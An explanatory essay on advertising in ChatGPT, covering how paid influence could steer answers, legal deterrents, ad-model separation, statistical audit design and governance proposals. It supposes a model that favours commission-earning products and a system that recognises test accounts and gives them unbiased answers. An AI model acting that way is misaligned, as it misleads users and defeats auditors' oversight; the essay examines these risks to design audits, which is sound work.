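If OpenAI sold influence over answers while still promising not to, regulators could sue it for deception. A specific promise would make their case easier because they could compare that promise with what the company did.

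Anyone enforcing the promise would need evidence that it had been broken. Selling influence over answers to thousands of advertisers takes contracts, invoices and engineers, so an employee might well reveal it. A model that has learned to favour expensive products because they earn bigger commissions leaves much less evidence.

Punishment can also come late, because the Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for breaking a later order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011 after the FTC accused it of misleading users about privacy, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

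A provider could raise the cost of cheating by writing a fixed payment into its terms of service. If OpenAI owed $10 to each of its 1.2 billion weekly users for secretly steering answers, exposure in the earlier example would cost $17 billion, and steering would be profitable only if the chance of exposure was below about 3.5%. But courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the real harm, and the provider would also have to agree not to change its terms without notice.

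Deception law can't stop a provider from openly abandoning its promise. If the provider tells users that its answers now include paid recommendations, it has broken its promise to them but is no longer lying.

### Keeping ads away from the model

A provider can make its promise easier to keep by separating the system that picks ads from the model that writes answers. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's ads executive, Assad Awan, describing the two as visually and technically separate. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets the conversation, runs the auctions and serves the ads. The ad system therefore needs information from the conversation, and the separation keeps ads out of answers only if the ad system sends no information back to the model that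 writes them.

Even a labelled ad can change a model's advice if the ad is in the model's input. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A provider may find it hard to keep every ad out of the input. If the mattress buyer asks whether the shop in the ad is any good, the model needs the shop's name to answer.

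Ads can also affect training even if the model is never shown one. Hitzig says OpenAI's principles forbid the company to maximise engagement solely to earn more from ads, but she cites reports that it already optimises for daily active users. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because OpenAI could say it wanted heavier use to win subscribers.

Separating the ads staff from the engineers who train the model would stop a salesperson from asking an engineer for a favour, but both teams would still answer to the same executives, who know how much the ads earn. An inspector could check that nobody who trains the model has a bonus tied to ad revenue and that the ads team can't edit the training data, but only with access to the company's records.

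### What does an auditor need to find out?

Qiu and Mei say an auditor should be able to identify a commercial intervention, estimate how much it changed the answer, and give users some way to contest it. The mattress buyer would learn that a shop paid, see what ChatGPT would otherwise have recommended, and be able to switch the influence off.

They divide commercial influence into four tiers, each of which needs a different kind of check. The mattress examples here are added for illustration.

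| Influence on | Mattress example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The product named | ChatGPT recommends a sponsor's mattress | Search answers for brand names |
| The framing | It suggests a new mattress for back pain and leaves out exercise | Compare with answers from a model free of the influence |
| The next step | It searches only a paying shop's catalogue | Trace why it chose that tool |
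| Lasting preferences | Over months, it teaches her to value a feature that only the sponsor sells | Follow users over time |

It is easy to find a brand name in an answer but much harder to tell whether it should be there. A model's answers to the same question vary by chance and can shift with small changes in wording, and the model may favour brands that never paid. Qiu and Mei add that existing quality measures catch false statements better than missing alternatives, so an answer that omits a cheaper mattress could score well.

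The marketing firm Floodlight has found a little reassuring evidence. According to the Star-Telegram, ChatGPT consistently recommended Ergobaby when asked about baby carriers, although Ergobaby hadn't bought ads and other companies' ads appeared with the answers. This shows that a brand doesn't have to pay to be recommended, but not whether Ergobaby would have appeared even more often if nobody had bought ads.

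### How many answers would an audit need?

Suppose auditors want to know whether a mattress company's ads make ChatGPT mention it more often. They collect one group of answers without the suspected influence and another group with it, then compare the share that mentions the brand. The number of answers they need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

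Here p₁ and p₂ are the mention rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Rise in mention rate | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 10% to 15% | About 680 |
| 10% to 12% | About 3,800 |
| 10% to 11% | About 14,700 |

If the share of mattress answers that mention a brand rose from 10% to 12%, no single user could detect the change, but the brand would gain 20,000 extra mentions in every million answers. A provider that wanted to avoid detection could therefore spread a small bias over many answers.

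Outsiders can collect samples of this size. In one study, researchers used 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts to hold more than 127,000 conversations, enough for about 16 comparisons with 3,800 answers in each group. They were studying who saw ads, so their results don't show whether the ads affected the answers.

The formula treats every answer as independent. Auditors who asked one question 3,800 times would learn little about mattress advice in general. They should ask many different questions and use the same ones for both groups.

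Auditors who check many brands would also accuse some innocent ones, about five in every 100 at a 5% false-alarm rate. They could cut that rate to 0.05%, but they would then need about 9,100 answers per group to detect a rise from 10% to 12%.

### Why not compare free and paid accounts?

Free users see ads and Plus subscribers don't, so an auditor might compare the answers the two groups get. If the free answers mentioned an advertiser more often, that would look like steering.

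But both plans can share the same bias. Suppose ChatGPT would mention the mattress company in 10% of answers without payment, and a training deal raises this to 12% on every plan. The auditor would find 12% in both groups and wrongly clear the provider. The comparison can also lead the auditor to suspect bias where there is none, because Plus includes models that cheaper plans don't. A stronger model might recommend different mattresses because it has more information about them.

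Auditors can avoid some of these errors by measuring the mention rate before and after a company starts advertising. Any constant bias cancels out when the two rates are compared. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) applies a similar idea to users simulated by a language model, comparing each user only with itself to cancel the model's fixed biases.

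Other things can change between the two dates, such as the version of ChatGPT, so auditors should also track a similar brand that isn't advertising. If the advertiser goes from 10% to 13% and the other brand from 10% to 11%, the campaign may account for two of the three points. Each measurement adds random error, so detecting those two points takes about 7,700 answers for each brand on each date, or roughly 31,000 in total.

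The advertiser might also have launched a new mattress that month, and reviewers might have praised it on websites that ChatGPT reads. Auditors could rule this out without OpenAI's help by recruiting companies that plan to advertise and tossing a coin to decide which ones start first. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a study in which researchers posed as a Facebook advertiser and ran ads for real jobs to test for discrimination. On ChatGPT, auditors would do better to work with real advertisers, since OpenAI requires advertisers to identify themselves truthfully.

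A before-and-after test still misses any influence that began before the first measurement or doesn't depend on ad campaigns. It wouldn't detect the training deal in the earlier example if the deal was already in force, and it wouldn't detect a general preference for shops that pay commissions. To find either, an auditor needs to see the provider's contracts and how it trained the model.

### Inside or outside?

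Outside auditors can choose their own questions and publish whatever they find, but they can't see the training process. Using fake accounts may break the law or the provider's rules, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* treats anti-fraud laws as an obstacle to such work. A provider could recognise test accounts and give them unbiased answers. Auditors could make this harder by asking real users to donate their conversations.

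Auditors with inside access can check much more than outsiders can. They could run the same question with the ad system on and off, inspect what the provider rewarded during training, and read its commercial agreements. But if the provider hires and pays the auditors, they have a reason to be lenient, and the provider may limit what they can examine.

OpenAI's ad policies describe checks on advertisers, ads and their landing pages, and where ads appear. The checks are sensible, but none tests whether an ad changed an answer.

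The rules of an audit matter as much as who carries it out. Meta agreed in a legal settlement to reduce discrimination in how it delivers ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined what would happen if Meta met the settlement's coverage requirements by applying its fix selectively to small advertisers. Most ads in the sample reached few people, while a small number reached very many. A company can therefore pass a test that counts ads without changing most of the ads people see. An audit of ChatGPT should give more weight to the questions people ask most and to those where bad advice would do the most harm.

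### A legal duty of loyalty

All the tools described so far depend on what the provider has promised. A duty of loyalty would apply whatever the provider promised, so it couldn't escape the duty by editing the promise on its website.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that some online companies should be "information fiduciaries". Doctors and lawyers have special duties because their clients tell them private things and can't easily judge their work, and Balkin thought people were similarly dependent on companies that collected their data. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed a related duty of loyalty in 2021, which would forbid companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them.

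Under such a duty, a provider could be liable for steering the mattress buyer to a $1,200 mattress when a $600 one suited her better, even if its terms of service mentioned commissions. She wouldn't have to show that the provider had lied.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that the interests of a business built on advertising constantly clash with those of its users. A strict duty to users, they said, might therefore outlaw the business, while a weak one would change little and distract lawmakers from breaking up or restructuring the largest companies. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when this costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would come first.

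Balkin seems right about the conflict between duties, but the worry about vagueness is harder to dismiss. A court could reasonably call a secretly steered answer disloyal. It is much less clear how the court should rule on a labelled ad for an overpriced mattress, or a free plan that the provider has made worse to sell subscriptions. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by applying the duty only to advice and defining a breach as letting a payment change a recommendation to the user's disadvantage.

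This narrower duty suits an AI assistant better than it suited Facebook, since people ask an assistant for advice. But someone would still have to prove that a payment changed the advice, so the duty would work best alongside audits.

### Hitzig's three alternatives

Hitzig accepts that ads can pay for access and doesn't consider them immoral. She rejects the choice between restricting AI to people who can afford it and funding it by exploiting what users reveal, and she offers three alternatives.

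Under her first proposal, businesses that use AI for valuable work would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. US telephone companies already pay into a similar fund, which keeps service affordable in rural areas and for people on low incomes. The surcharge would reduce the provider's need for ad money, and so its temptation to steer answers.

To replace $3 billion in ad revenue, OpenAI would need a surcharge of roughly 9% on everything else it sells, or more if only businesses paid. Its business customers could then switch to a rival with few free users to support. The telephone fund avoids this problem because the law makes all carriers contribute, so a surcharge on AI would probably also have to be compulsory. OpenAI describes advertising as one pillar of a business that includes subscriptions and sales to companies, and it shows no sign of wanting to give it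 up. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds that an expected stock-market listing would increase the pressure for fast revenue growth.

She also proposes putting users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to serve the users. Her example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store their health data and decide, case by case, whether researchers may use it. They also elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests.

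This could stop a provider from choosing ads based on years of private conversations. It would do less to keep answers independent, because a provider can steer someone who asks about mattresses toward an advertiser's product without knowing anything else about her. Case-by-case decisions also work better for occasional research requests than for an ad system that handles a huge number of conversations a day.

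Hitzig's remaining proposal would allow ads but give an independent board binding power over them. Experts and representatives of users would decide which conversations the company could use for targeting, which policy changes counted as major, and what the company had to tell users. She points to German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, and to Meta's Oversight Board, whose content rulings Meta has to follow. She concedes that critics have questioned how effective Meta's board is.

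As Hitzig describes it, the board would mainly control data and disclosure. To protect answers as well, it would need the power to order audits, read commercial contracts and see how the company trains its models. It would also need members and funding that the company couldn't take away. She recalls that Facebook promised its users a vote on policy changes and then abolished the votes.
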